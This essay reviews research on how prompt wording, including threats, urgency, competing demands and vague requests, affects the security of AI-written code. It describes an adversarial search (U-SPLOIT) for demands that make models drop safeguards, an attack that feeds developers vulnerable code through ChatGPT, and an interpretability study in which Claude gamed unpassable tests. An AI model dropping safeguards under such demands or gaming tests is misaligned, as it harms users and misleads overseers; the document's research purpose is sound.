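*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) found that tone affected GPT and Llama in a few humanities subjects, such as philosophy and law, but had no significant effect on Gemini. When it pooled all subjects, the effects largely disappeared.

*I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested threats and offers of tips on difficult academic questions and found no meaningful effect on overall performance. By contrast, Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said in 2025 that "models tend to do better if you threaten them", as Search Engine Journal reported. In the study, performance on individual questions did change sharply with the wording, but the researchers could not predict which questions would be affected. A developer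 who tries a threat once and gets a better answer has probably seen one of these changes.

Such swings are more likely to look like a general effect in a small study. In *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025), GPT-4o answered 84.8% of questions correctly when the user was very rude and 80.8% when the user was very polite. The test had only 50 questions, so this is a gap of two questions.

Results for a single model can also conflict. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with a threatening tone in a 2026 paper also called *Mind Your Tone*. But *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026) tested the model on 570 questions and found that it did best with a neutral tone (90.1%, against 88.6% with a threat). The first paper had suggested that the threat helped by triggering the model's separate thinking stage. The second experiment switched that stage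 off, which may explain the different result.

None of these studies measured security. They suggest that the Llama result may not apply to GPT, Gemini or Claude, but a closed model that answers exam questions equally well under a threat could still leave a safeguard out of its code.

### Hurry without a threat

In their abstract, Deaconu and colleagues attribute the worst results to prompts "emphasizing urgency", and they advise developers to avoid both urgent and coercive language. But neither pressure prompt mentions time. The prompts contain an order, surveillance, a threat and a demand for the highest standard, which is closer to the opposite of "just get it done". The experiment is evidence about coercion, and it doesn't show what happens when a developer writes that a demonstration starts in an hour.

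No published experiment appears to have tested whether adding "quickly", "just a prototype" or a deadline to a single coding request changes the security of the code. *Benchmarking Prompt Engineering Techniques for Secure Code Generation with GPT Models* (2025) noted that only a few studies had examined how prompt changes of any kind affect code security.

The closest test of time pressure is *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025), which gave six open-weight models 2,017 questions with known answers on common sense, school mathematics and advanced science. Each question was asked twice, once with a normal prompt and once with an added sentence such as "I'm in a big hurry right now". The added sentence shortened answers by an average of 10.6% on common sense, 8.4% on mathematics and 5.5% on science. Accuracy hardly changed on common sense and mathematics, and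 tended to rise on science.

Three of the six models were also tested in Deaconu and colleagues' experiment, so at least some of them do respond to hurry. However, unchanged accuracy is weak evidence about security, because a question with one correct answer resembles a functional test, which would not reveal that a model told to hurry had shortened its code by leaving out input checks. Some of the added sentences also asked for the answer "quickly", which a model may reasonably treat as a request for a brief answer.

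In *Prompt Stability in Code LLMs*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025) rewrote the exercises in HumanEval as developers in eight emotional states, including stress, anxiety and frustration, might phrase them. They kept each function's name and inputs fixed. They produced 14,760 variants and tested 14 open models, but scored only whether the programs worked. Adding a security check to the same design would partly answer whether a developer's tone affects the security of the code, although HumanEval's short exercises contain few opportunities for a serious flaw.

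The effect of "just a prototype" is harder to test, because the phrase may change the task. The developer may mean that only colleagues will run the program, which would make a missing safeguard less clearly a mistake, but may equally plan to put it online next week. A fair experiment would have to specify in the request who will use the prototype, for instance by stating that customers will.

*Broken by Default* (2026) partly tested the opposite phrase, "production-ready". It gave five models 50 coding tasks, first without special instructions and then with a system prompt that asked for production-ready code. The average vulnerability rate fell from 64.8% to 60.8%. But the system prompt also told the models to follow security best practices and guard against a specific kind of error, so "production-ready" may have had no effect.

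Users in a real hurry rarely just add a sentence about a deadline to their usual request. *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* (2026), a benchmark for coding assistants, includes a simulated user called the Deadline Scripter, who writes short, urgent messages, pastes in error output without reading it and cares little about security. If requests from such users led to less secure code, the cause could be missing details or repeated demands for a fix rather than the mention of a deadline. A controlled test would have to add the deadline to an otherwise complete request.

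### The terse-answer explanation

Deaconu and colleagues suggest that coercive wording is a statistical cue for short, task-focused answers, which may accompany such wording in training text. A model that answers this way might leave out comments, explanations and checks.

If brevity is the cause, pressured answers should be shorter. A polite request for a short program should make the code similarly insecure, although that would be a competing requirement rather than framing. The model should also mainly omit safeguards that take extra lines. In the shop's lookup, comparing the visitor's sorting column with a list of permitted names takes several lines, so a model writing short code might skip it. A parameterised query takes no more lines than a concatenated one, so the model should still use it.

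The experiment's results fit this account badly. The first pressure prompt reduced the number of comments on LiveCodeBench, as the account predicts. But the exchange prompt also reduced comments, and it drew fewer warnings than the pressure prompts. The second pressure prompt raised warnings without clearly changing the number of comments. An overall test found no effect of tactic on comments (p = 0.73), so even the supporting evidence is weak.

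The length of the code is a bigger problem. On LiveCodeBench the tactic made no detectable difference to the number of lines (p = 0.98). On SWE-bench Verified the first pressure prompt produced longer code than the neutral prompt (p = 0.0025, d = 0.21). Deaconu and colleagues suggest that urgent prompts might lead a model to write exhaustive answers that head off further questions. This may be true, but if pressure can make code either shorter or longer, the explanation cannot be proved wrong unless it also specifies when each should happen.

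Kumar and Dobariya's experiment provides a further check, since they demanded an instant answer in their threatening prompt and warned the model that its environment would be wiped after a mistake. The table uses their published averages to show how answer length changed under this threat.

| Model | Threat compared with neutral prompt | Threat compared with polite prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3% shorter | 6% shorter |
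| GPT-5 nano | 1% longer | 10% shorter |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% longer | About the same |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 31% longer | 27% shorter |

These data cannot show whether threats shorten answers, because there was no baseline prompt without instructions about length or care. The threat lengthened the answers of three models out of four compared with the neutral prompt, but the neutral prompt encouraged brevity by asking for "the single letter" of the correct option. Compared with the polite prompt, which made no such request, the threat shortened the answers of three models. However, the polite prompt told the model to consider the question carefully, which may have lengthened its answers.

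A better experiment would vary threat and length separately. Researchers could give the same coding tasks with and without a threat, and either leave the length open or ask for a full answer with explanations. If the threat raised the insecure output rate equally in both length conditions, brevity would not be the cause. If the effect vanished when the model had to write a full answer, that would support the idea that threats lead to insecure code by shortening answers.

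A looser version of the account would be harder to refute. Coercive wording might resemble sources where the code is careless regardless of length, such as hasty exchanges on a programming forum. Concatenated queries could then become more common under pressure even though they don't make the code shorter. Researchers could test this by checking whether orders and threats precede worse code in a model's publicly available training data. Deaconu and colleagues did not examine any training data.

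Research on the internal activity of models suggests another possible mechanism. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* examines patterns of activity in Claude that correspond to emotions. According to The Decoder, the researchers gave the model programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The pattern for desperation grew stronger after failed attempts, and in one example the model then wrote a shortcut that satisfied the tests without solving the general problem. Such cheating became more common when the researchers artificially strengthened the desperation pattern and rarer when they strengthened the one for calm.

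This is better evidence of a cause than the terse-answer account has, because the researchers changed the internal state directly. Its link to threats is still a guess, because the model's own failures set off the desperation, not anything the user wrote, and cheating on a test is different from leaving a security hole. Desperation also may not be the best description. In *Breaking Bad* (2026), targeting a pattern that represents a task going badly reduced cheating more than targeting desperation did.

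If threats work through a state of this kind, they should do the most harm on hard tasks, where the model is already failing. Deaconu and colleagues looked for this using LiveCodeBench's grading of puzzles as easy, medium or hard. They found no significant evidence that the tactics' effect on security warnings depended on difficulty, though warnings about contest puzzles are a poor way to detect such a pattern.

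## Requirements that compete with security

Developers under pressure often add requirements, such as shorter code, faster responses, support for an old server or one more feature. To meet such a requirement, a model may leave out a safeguard that the developer didn't mention.

Suppose the shop wants its order search to accept part of a customer's name. A placeholder still works, because the program can add SQL's wildcard character to the value before passing it to the query. But the model has to rewrite the query and may fall back on concatenation. A demand for simplicity may also lead the model to drop checks that take up lines without visible effect, such as the list of permitted sorting columns.

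Low latency conflicts with safeguards that are slow on purpose. Good password storage uses a slow hash function so that a thief who steals the stored hashes cannot test billions of guesses, but replacing it with a fast one looks like an easy way to reduce latency. Code that must support an old runtime may lack the obvious safe tool. Python's `secrets` module, which generates unguessable tokens, was added in version 3.6. Older versions offer a secure alternative, but it is less familiar than the ordinary random number generator.

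The same demand can be harmless in one task and impossible to meet securely in another. A ban on outside libraries doesn't make the order lookup less secure, since Python's built-in database module supports placeholders. But Python's standard library has no modern encryption cipher, so a model that must encrypt messages under the same ban may invent a weak scheme. How strict the demand is also matters. A login page can still use slow password hashing if it must respond within half a second, but not if it must respond within a millisecond.

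### Three classes of demand on 75 tasks

Li and colleagues tested such demands on 75 tasks, three for each of 25 CWEs. They took 53 of the tasks from two existing benchmarks and had a language model write the other 22, which they checked by hand. Four models attempted each task in Python, and the researchers kept only the tasks for which a model's first program worked and passed the security tests. U-SPLOIT then altered these requests by adding demands for extra functionality (such as another output format), implementation constraints (such as support for an old runtime) without dictating how to meet them, or trade-off demands (such as letting users supply their own query logic).

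Li and colleagues counted a security regression only if the new program still did its original job. They counted rejecting dangerous input, returning an error and returning nothing as secure. When a request added functionality, they ignored flaws that existed only in the new feature. Their XML example still counted because the request for partial matching also made the existing exact search vulnerable.

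| Model | Tasks first solved securely | Regressions: added functionality | Regressions: implementation constraints | Regressions: trade-off demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-chat | 49 of 75 | 85.7% | 61.2% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 54 of 75 | 85.2% | 57.4% | 98.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37 of 75 | 83.3% | 61.1% | 97.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 55 of 75 | 81.8% | 56.4% | 94.4% |

GPT-5.2-chat initially solved 54 of the 75 tasks (72.0%) securely. Under implementation constraints, 31 of those 54 regressed, which is the 57.4% in the table. The share of tasks solved securely therefore fell by 41.3 percentage points, to 23 of 75 (30.7%).

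The 30.7% is calculated by multiplying the starting rate by one minus the regression rate, so it isn't a new measurement of all 75 tasks. The calculation assumes that the 21 tasks the model failed at first would still fail with the added demand, and that the 23 programs without a regression still work. It can't be converted into a rate of insecure output, because the 21 failures include programs that were broken rather than insecure.

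Li and colleagues describe Gemini as the most robust model. It solved the most tasks securely at first, but its regression rates under added functionality and implementation constraints are within five points of every other model's. With about 50 tasks per model, chance could easily produce gaps this small.

### Results by type of weakness

The next table combines the four models, so each weakness contributes 12 attempts to its category.

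| Type of weakness | First solved securely | Regressions: added functionality | Regressions: implementation constraints | Regressions: trade-off demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection and parsing | 52 of 84 (61.9%) | 65.4% | 48.1% | 90.4% |
| Input validation | 18 of 36 (50.0%) | 94.4% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Authorisation | 40 of 60 (66.7%) | 92.5% | 57.9% | 97.4% |
| Cryptographic misuse | 56 of 60 (93.3%) | 89.1% | 54.5% | 100% |
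| Resource and system misuse | 29 of 60 (48.3%) | 89.7% | 77.8% | 89.7% |

The contrast was sharpest in cryptography. The models almost always chose sound encryption, salts and signature checks when the request contained no other requirements, but abandoned them 100% of the time under trade-off demands. Li and colleagues call this a gap between knowledge and action. But a trade-off demand cannot be met without breaking the original rule, so the result also means that no model refused or found a way to keep the protection.

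Input validation looks the most fragile, but its rates are based on 18 programs and only two weaknesses. The third weakness is excluded because no model initially solved any of its tasks securely.

Injection looks the most resilient, mainly because of one weakness type, CWE-943, which covers attacks on database queries, including SQL injection. The models' first solutions were secure in 11 of 12 attempts. None of those 11 regressed when U-SPLOIT added a feature, and one regressed under implementation constraints. Without CWE-943, the regression rate for injection under added functionality rises from 65.4% to 83%, close to the overall average. The shop's lookup may therefore be one of the safer places to ask for an extra feature, although 11 programs are too few to rely on.

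The researchers also ran Gemini on versions of the tasks in C and JavaScript. Under implementation constraints, 61.5% of the C programs regressed, compared with 56.4% in Python and 55.1% in JavaScript, but under added functionality C had the lowest rate of the three. These figures don't support the researchers' conclusion that C is significantly more susceptible. C does stand out at the starting point, where Gemini solved only 52.0% of the tasks securely, compared with 73.3% in Python.

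### Why ordinary requests should do less harm

These rates describe demands that an attacker has searched for. U-SPLOIT tailored demands to each task and the model's own secure solution, and had up to three rounds to find one that worked. Between the first and last rounds, the regression rate rose from 51.3% to 83.6% for added functionality, by 19.5 points to about 58% for implementation constraints, and from 83.1% to about 94% for trade-off demands. Part of each rise would occur even if every attempt had the same modest chance of success, because only one attempt has to succeed.

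When the benchmark's tests found no flaw, a model compared the two programs and wrote a new test for any weakening of security it noticed in the second. Such tests can expose real flaws that the benchmark missed. But nobody looked for flaws that only the first program had, so the procedure could only add regressions. The regressions found only by new tests made up 36.8% of the total under added functionality, 55.8% under implementation constraints and 9.3% under trade-off demands. (The caption attributes these counts to Gemini alone, but they match the totals for all four models.) With only the benchmark's tests, the three regression rates would be about 53%, 26% and 85%.

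Demands that led one model to write insecure code often failed on another. Li and colleagues measured this on 33 tasks that all four models had first solved securely. Implementation constraints that had succeeded against DeepSeek caused security regressions in the other models only 5.0% to 15.8% of the time. Demands for added functionality transferred between most pairs of models 25% to 45% of the time. Trade-off demands that had succeeded against DeepSeek, however, also succeeded against every other model more than 87% of the time.

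Ordinary users do not choose their requests for their effect on a particular model, so the transfer rates probably reflect ordinary use better than the headline figures do. The transfer rates may still be too high, because every demand had already succeeded against one model, and a task counted as a success if any one of its several demands worked. For an attacker who knows which assistant a company uses, the headline figures are still the relevant ones.

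The paper's main text and appendices report no control with a harmless extra requirement, so some regressions could have come from changing the request at all. This could explain the 5% to 16% transfer rate for implementation constraints, but the effect of trade-off demands is too large for that.

Another experiment suggests how large such background changes can be. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Poster*, gave eight models requests in which the desired function conflicted with secure practice, then repeated the requests with security guidance added. Despite the guidance, up to 19% of the outputs went from secure to vulnerable. Only 48% had been secure without it, so if the two figures describe the same outputs, up to about two in five of the secure ones became vulnerable. Ma and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, which produces more random variation than the temperature of 0 used by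 Li and colleagues.

The same experiment also tested conflicting requests that nobody had optimised against a model. These original requests drew on GitHub issues, programmers' forum posts, developer logs and some hand-written examples, and 52% of the outputs were vulnerable. Some asked for things that are insecure in themselves, such as switching off certificate checks, so the closest comparison is with trade-off demands, for which Li and colleagues found regression rates of 92% to 98%. The 52% is lower even though it includes tasks that the models might have got wrong anyway. U-SPLOIT's search probably explains much of the gap, though the tasks and detection methods also differed.

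Evidence on everyday implementation constraints is limited. *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* (2025) asked three models to redo 17 correct repairs to open-source projects so that they would run faster, use less memory or be easier to maintain. It found no statistically significant change in the security problems that CodeQL detected, but most of the repairs had no such problems before or after, which left little to compare. When Claude Sonnet 4 had to make its code easier to maintain, CodeQL reported new security problems in three repairs. Three changes cannot be statistically significant even if all of them go the same way, so this null result does not rule out a sizeable effect.

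*Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (Rawal, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of adding features by comparing a complete request with one that introduced the functions over three messages. With three messages, the share of Claude Opus 4's programs that both worked and were secure fell from 51.9% to 30.8%. The share that worked but were insecure rose only from 12.7% to 14.7%, so most of the loss came from broken code.

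Among the programs that worked, however, the insecure share rose from about 20% to 32%. GPT-5's share rose less, from 17.5% to 25.4%. These comparisons are rough because the working programs in the two conditions may not have solved the same tasks. The three messages also led to the same final function as the single one, so the comparison measured the effect of building a function in stages rather than the effect of having more to build.

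Ordinary feature requests may therefore make working code less secure, but no experiment here found a regression rate anywhere near 80% without a search. There is even less evidence that ordinary demands for speed or simplicity make code less secure.

### Whether stated goals beat unstated ones

Li and colleagues explain their results by the difference between what a request states and what it leaves to the programmer. Their argument needs four premises:

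1. The model is able to write the secure program.
2. The request states the new demand but leaves the security requirement implicit.
3. An insecure program meets the new demand more easily than a secure one.
4. In that situation the model gives more weight to the stated demand.

The experiment's design guarantees much of this, because it kept only tasks that the model had already solved securely at least once. *DualGauge* (2025), a benchmark that tests function and security together, also suggests that models know the requirements but apply them inconsistently. Even the strongest model it tested wrote a working and fully secure program less than 15% of the time in every language, and neither longer reasoning nor specialised training in code reliably helped. The lack of improvement is not very strong evidence, because longer reasoning would also fail to help a model that had never learned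 the requirements.

Models also neglect unstated requirements outside security. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions, with a total of 60 requirements that the prompts sometimes stated and sometimes omitted. On average, models met a requirement 22.6% less often when the prompt omitted it, and their success varied more than twice as much from one prompt to another. They still met 41.1% of unstated requirements almost perfectly, but only 22.9% of the conditional ones, which apply in special cases, such as warning a traveller about bad weather. Security requirements resemble conditional ones because a missing check matters only when someone supplies hostile input.

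The insecure program may not actually have an advantage. In the XML example, the model responded to the request for less complex code by replacing a parameterised query with a concatenated one that was hardly simpler. A model that compared how well the two programs met the request would have had little reason to switch. Perhaps a request for simple code merely makes the model imitate simple code from its training data, whether or not the result is any simpler.

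The model may give more weight to the stated demand, or it may follow each requirement less reliably as the number of requirements grows, without favouring the stated ones. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy could drop by 19% as they put more requirements into one prompt, and all of those requirements were explicit. If the number of requirements is the cause, a neutral demand should displace security about as often as a demand for simplicity. The missing control would have distinguished between the two explanations.

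*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) offers some support for the rival explanation, though it measured only whether code worked. GPT-4o mini solved 82.9% of problems when the prompt added extreme urgency, and 73.2% when it combined demands about output format, an expert role and moderate urgency. Problems solved only with the single addition outnumbered those solved only with the combination by 3.67 to 1 (p = 0.004). But this comparison exaggerates the harm from adding demands, because it sets the best single condition against the worst combination. Prompts with the strictest format demand averaged better results than prompts with no format demand (82.0% against 78.1%).

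Neither account explains why two weaknesses with the same starting rate gave opposite results. For both database queries and path traversal, a flaw that lets a visitor reach files outside the permitted folder, the models initially wrote secure programs in 11 of 12 attempts. When functionality was added, none of the database programs regressed, but all 11 path programs did. In both cases, the request didn't state the security requirement. A model may reliably write secure code in plain tasks because the habit is deeply ingrained or because the task looks familiar, and the starting rate alone doesn't show which.

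A direct test of this explanation would state the exact security requirement alongside the competing demand, for instance that text from visitors must never run as a query. If the explanation is right, most of the regressions should disappear. Li and colleagues tried only a general reminder to write secure code, which reduced the regressions modestly. The small effect counts somewhat against the explanation, but a general reminder doesn't specify which safeguard the code needs.

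### "Reward hacking" as a name for it

In their introduction, Li and colleagues call the behaviour reward hacking. The term normally means scoring well on a measurable stand-in for a goal while violating the goal itself. A model in training might, for example, learn to pass tests by detecting them instead of solving the problem. In this comparison, the stated demand is the stand-in and safe, useful software is the real goal.

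However, each model in the experiment only answered a longer request. The researchers didn't train the models or score several answers and keep the best, so the experiment contained no reward. The models' answers may reflect earlier training that rewarded working code and ignored security, but showing this would require comparing versions of a model from before and after such training. In their conclusion, the researchers use the more cautious phrase "reward-hacking-like tendency".

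The name fits trade-off demands especially badly. A model that lets users write their own queries because the request requires it has met the actual demand, not a stand-in for it. "Dropping an unstated requirement" describes all three classes without implying a cause.

### Obedience or failure

It is debatable whether obeying a trade-off demand is a mistake, since the user gets the feature they described. Some legitimate software is meant to do what the security test forbids. For example, a database administrator's console runs whatever SQL its user types, and a model that refused to build one would be useless for that job. Software owners may also accept a risk for good reasons, such as needing to connect to an old machine that supports only outdated encryption. On this view, U-SPLOIT's security tests check for a requirement that the request removed, and GPT-5.2-chat's 98% regression rate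 shows that it follows instructions.

However, the person making the demand may not have the right to waive the rule. In the attack that Li and colleagues study, the demand comes from an outsider, and the developer who passes it on may not see how the convenience weakens security.

The details of the XML example support this side. The trade-off demand was that expert users be able to write their own query logic. But the function received only the data, a username and a name, none of which showed whether the user was an expert. The model's code let every user write query logic. A careful programmer would have noticed that the function needed more information about the user to do what the request described.

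Both arguments have force because the same code can be acceptable on an administrator's own machine and negligent on a public website. In either case, the model can tell the user about the risk a feature creates. The fairest way to score a trade-off demand would therefore be to record separately whether the model complied and whether it disclosed the risk. U-SPLOIT's tests examine only how the program behaves, so a program scores the same with or without a clear warning.

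The classes can also be hard to tell apart. Two of them are supposed to allow a secure answer, and Li and colleagues checked 30 successful demands from each. All 30 implementation constraints did allow one, as did 29 of the 30 added features. The exception asked for compatibility with an old encryption format that the security test prohibited, so no program could have passed. One such case in 30 has little effect on the overall result, but the automatic check missed it, and a hurried developer might too.

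Models sometimes disclose the risk. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) describes a model that wrote insecure code and added the comment "This is HIGHLY insecure in a real application!" The comment shows that the model could recognise the flaw, and it gives an attentive developer a chance to object. But the program is still insecure, and a developer who copies the code without reading it will miss the warning.

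Many people may submit vulnerable code that ChatGPT gives them. In *Beware EviLLM*, Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026) showed that an outsider with access to a developer's ChatGPT account or browser can cause the developer to receive vulnerable code. They had 21 people use ChatGPT for two short programming tasks (a database of user comments and an encryption tool) while one of two versions of the attack was running. With the first version, 7 of 8 participants submitted code containing both planted flaws, and with the second, 10 of 13 did.

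Only two of the 21 reported anything odd. One submitted vulnerable code anyway, and the other submitted clean code but thought the strange text was left over from the previous participant. Most participants were graduate students with security training, so a lack of training is unlikely to be the main reason.

The sample is small, and people reviewing code for a real product might take more care than volunteers in a short exercise. Ryu and colleagues also describe no comparison group using an unaltered ChatGPT, so the results don't show how many participants would have submitted flawed code without the attack. Still, the results weaken the argument that users get what they asked for, because users can accept a risk only if they know about it, and these participants mostly didn't notice flaws in programs short enough to read in a few minutes.

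### When the user asks for the flaw itself

An explicit order for vulnerable code removes that doubt. In *Explicit Vulnerability Generation with LLMs*, Bosnak, Moslemi and colleagues (2025) gave such orders to three small open models, Qwen2, Mistral and Gemma, each with 7 billion parameters. They asked for C programs with five kinds of flaw and used an automatic checker to look for the flaws. Each model received 2,040 requests in the main experiment.

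The published success rates are easy to misread. For example, Gemma scored 98.6% on buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for its data, but that is a share of only the programs in which the checker found some vulnerability. It excludes programs that didn't compile or contained no detectable flaw. Dividing the paper's counts by all 2,040 requests gives success rates of 47% for Gemma, 39% for Qwen2 and 21% for Mistral.

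Even these figures do not measure how often the models obeyed, because a model may try to write a flawed program and produce one that won't compile. Mistral's output often did not compile. All three models were also bad at writing use-after-free errors, in which a program uses memory it has already given up. In the main experiment, no more than 6% of the vulnerable programs that were meant to have this flaw had it. The models probably lacked the skill, since they had no obvious reason to refuse to write this flaw while writing others.

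Some apparent successes may not be obedience either. In a second experiment, with requests derived from existing vulnerable programs, Gemma wrote a common kind of buffer overflow 91 times when the intended flaw was an arithmetic error. A model that makes this mistake unprompted will often seem to comply when asked for it. To distinguish obedience from unprompted error, Bosnak and colleagues would have needed to request the same programs without mentioning a flaw.

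## Vague, informal and incomplete requests

Many users who receive insecure code left something out of their request, without asking for a flaw or adding a demand that competes with security. Hurried users do this often. A message such as "need order lookup for the site asap" adds urgency, which is framing, but it also omits the inputs, the output and who may see the results. As a result, many more programs would satisfy it than would satisfy a complete request. Deaconu and colleagues varied the tone of complete requests, while other researchers have removed information without mentioning any hurry.

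### From expert to novice

*Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* uses the word "normativity" for the quality of a request, meaning how clear, complete and consistent it is. The researchers wrote 165 tasks, five for each of 33 CWEs, and published them as a benchmark called CWE-BENCH-PYTHON. Each task asks for a single Python function, and they worded each one at four levels:

- **L0, the expert engineer:** the request is precise and detailed enough to be unambiguous.
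- **L1, the intermediate developer:** the goal and main steps are clear, but the request only sketches some edge cases.
- **L2, the junior programmer:** the request gives the goal and a rough structure, but omits data types, the checking of inputs and error handling.
- **L3, the novice:** the request states only a business need, with no technical details, and sometimes contradicts itself.

All four versions were about equally long, so brevity cannot explain a difference between them. None contained security advice or suggested an insecure method. An invented pair of requests for the shop shows the contrast, with about 40 words in each:

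| Level | Request |
|---|---|
| L0 | Write a Python function `get_order(db, customer_id, order_id)`. Both numbers are positive integers. If the order exists and belongs to that customer, return its date, items and total as a dictionary. If it does not, return `None`. If either number is invalid, raise a `ValueError`. |
| L3 | Write something in Python for our shop so that people can look at an order again after they have bought things. They keep phoning us to ask what they ordered, so it should show them everything, but not too much detail. |

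Ten models answered the benchmark's requests. The next table gives the share of insecure programs in each of eight broad CWE categories, with the models combined. The last row is a simple average of the eight.

| Category of weakness | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling of errors and unusual conditions | 23.1% | 26.9% | 32.7% | 58.6% |
| Access control | 13.6% | 15.0% | 27.8% | 49.8% |
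| Control flow | 14.8% | 18.8% | 22.0% | 36.4% |
| Management of resources | 18.4% | 27.9% | 24.4% | 34.6% |
| Protection mechanisms, such as encryption | 31.9% | 32.4% | 35.5% | 38.0% |
| Comparisons | 11.3% | 12.3% | 10.0% | 18.1% |
| Neutralising hostile input, including SQL injection | 31.3% | 32.6% | 27.1% | 30.8% |
| Calculations | 4.8% | 4.6% | 4.8% | 4.4% |
| Average | 18.6% | 21.3% | 23.0% | 33.8% |

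The average rises by about 15 points from L0 to L3, and about 11 of those points come from the last step. Ordinary sloppiness, up to the junior programmer's level, adds only four or five points. The averages for the two reworded sets of requests are within two points of these at every level, so the pattern doesn't depend on the exact wording.

The effect also depends on the type of flaw. For code that handles hostile input, such as the shop's original lookup, the expert's request did no better than the novice's. The researchers suggest that the most direct way to write such code is insecure, and that clear instructions may even steer a model towards it.

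The steep rise for error handling results partly from the test design. An L0 request describes which errors to handle and an L2 request doesn't, but the test checks whether the program handles errors in both cases. The design can't explain all of the rise, because the largest jump came between L2 and L3, and L2 requests already lacked the description of errors.

Access control has a similar problem. In the invented L0 request, the condition that the order "belongs to that customer" is both an ordinary functional detail and the security requirement. The researchers barred security directives from their requests, so they would presumably have cut this condition, which would leave an expert's request incomplete.

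The paper reports that the rate of insecure code rose in all ten models, and more steeply in the larger ones. It also reports that CodeQwen1.5, a small model with 7 billion parameters, wrote markedly more secure code than Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers say they counted only programs that worked, which may explain this result, because a weak model that fails the harder tasks would be judged mostly on easy ones.

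The paper may not have excluded broken programs, though. Every percentage in the table fits a total of 480, 640 or 800 programs, depending on the category. Each category's total is the same at all four levels, even though a separate check in the paper found that the share of working programs fell markedly from L0 to L3. If the count includes broken programs, some of the flaws may be in code that nobody could have used.

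The researchers identified insecure programs by automatically comparing them with an expert-written checklist for each CWE. They later repeated the assessment using a vote among three LLM judges, and the upward trend remained. Two of the judges, GPT-4o and Grok-3, were also among the models tested. A vote also doesn't show whether the judges make the same errors on answers to vague requests as to precise ones.

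### Deleting one phrase at a time

In *The Language of Security*, Cicalese, Della Porta and colleagues (2026) removed much smaller pieces from requests. They took 150 requests from *LLMSecEval* (2023), a dataset of descriptions that OpenAI's Codex wrote of programs from Pearce and colleagues' Copilot experiment. They then used software that divides sentences into grammatical parts to produce 4,320 variants per programming language, each missing one part. Three open models wrote code from these variants in Python, Java and C, and CodeQL checked it.

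| Language and model | Insecure, intact requests | Insecure, one part deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Python, Qwen 2.5 | 40.7% | 45.5% |
| Python, Phi-4 | 38.0% | 45.2% |
| Python, Athene-V2 | 37.3% | 39.1% |
| Java, Qwen 2.5 | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| Java, Phi-4 | 9.2% | 8.4% |
| Java, Athene-V2 | 5.5% | 9.6% |
| C, Qwen 2.5 | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| C, Phi-4 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| C, Athene-V2 | 1.4% | 0.5% |

The paper reports that deletions lowered the rate in Python, but its figures show a rise for all three models. With only 150 intact requests, a seven-point gap could be due to chance. In C, CodeQL flagged one or two programs per model for the intact requests and 14 to 21 among more than 4,200 variants, too few for the researchers to run reliable tests.

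In Python, the rate of insecure programs rose most when adverbs such as "how" and "when" were deleted. Between 70% and 85% of the resulting programs were insecure, 1.73 to 1.88 times the rate for other deletions. Deleting a verb phrase raised the rate by a relative 12% to 15% for two of the models. The position of the deleted phrase mattered more than its type. The rate was 1.25 to 1.3 times as high for deletions from the second sentence, and about twice as high for deletions from the sixth sentence onwards. In Java, the type of phrase made no significant difference, but the rate was 1.6 to 2.3 times as high for deletions from the first sentence.

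Cicalese and colleagues conclude that the end of a Python request contains conditions that keep the code safe. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they compared each group of variants with all the other variants rather than with the original, complete requests. Only a request with at least six sentences can lose part of its sixth. Such requests probably describe bigger programs with more to get wrong, and might have produced insecure code without any deletion.

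The samples were also small. The published percentages are consistent with 22 variants with a deletion from the sixth sentence and eight with a deletion from the eighth, and the result for "how" and "when" appears to come from 27 variants. Some of those deletions would barely affect the meaning, since "a page where users log in" is still clear without "where". Such words may also be more common in requests for risky programs.

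The paper's discussion also omits any deletion that went with a significantly lower rate. If late deletions have above-average rates, early ones must have below-average rates, so readers see only half of the pattern. Comparing every variant with its own original would avoid both problems, and the existing data would allow it. Until then, the paper's warning that shortening a prompt can be a security risk has little direct support.

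### When more detail made code worse

In *When AI Takes the Wheel*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026) found the opposite effect in Chrome extensions, small programs that add functions to the browser. An extension may have permission to read cookies or download files, so it must not carry out commands from just any website. They wrote short descriptions of 140 extensions that earlier studies had found vulnerable. Nine models built each extension up to 12 times, using a system prompt with the instruction that it work "correctly and securely".

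A static analyser traced whether data from untrusted pages could reach the browser's privileged functions. It was unusually reliable, making only two errors in the 200 extensions that the researchers checked by hand. They didn't test whether the extensions worked.

The paper's main vulnerability rate is the share of descriptions for which at least one of 12 attempts was vulnerable. It ranges from about 19% to 50%, depending on the model. For GPT-4o, the rate was 29%, but only 115 of its 1,680 attempts, or about 7%, were vulnerable.

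Liu and colleagues then added details to the descriptions, such as how the original extension had implemented a feature or which browser functions it had used. They report that this "largely increased" the vulnerability rate for most models, in some cases to 60% or more. They give no table of these results, so the size of the increase for each model is unknown.

### What kind of detail

The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the researchers added different kinds of detail. An L0 request in CWE-BENCH-PYTHON includes more detail about what the function must do, but the rules for writing it forbade advice on how to implement it. The longer Chrome descriptions did include implementation details, and these came from extensions known to be vulnerable, so a model that followed them closely could have copied the flawed design. Some of these requests may have come close to unintentionally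 asking for insecure code. Describing secure extensions in the same detail would test this explanation.

A more detailed request can also add features, and each feature may introduce a flaw. Suppose each feature has a 5% chance of containing a flaw, independently of the others. A program with four features then has an 18.5% chance of containing at least one flaw, and a program with eight has a 33.7% chance. If better instructions halved the risk per feature but doubled the number of features from four to eight, the chance would be 18.3%, almost the same as for the original four-feature program.

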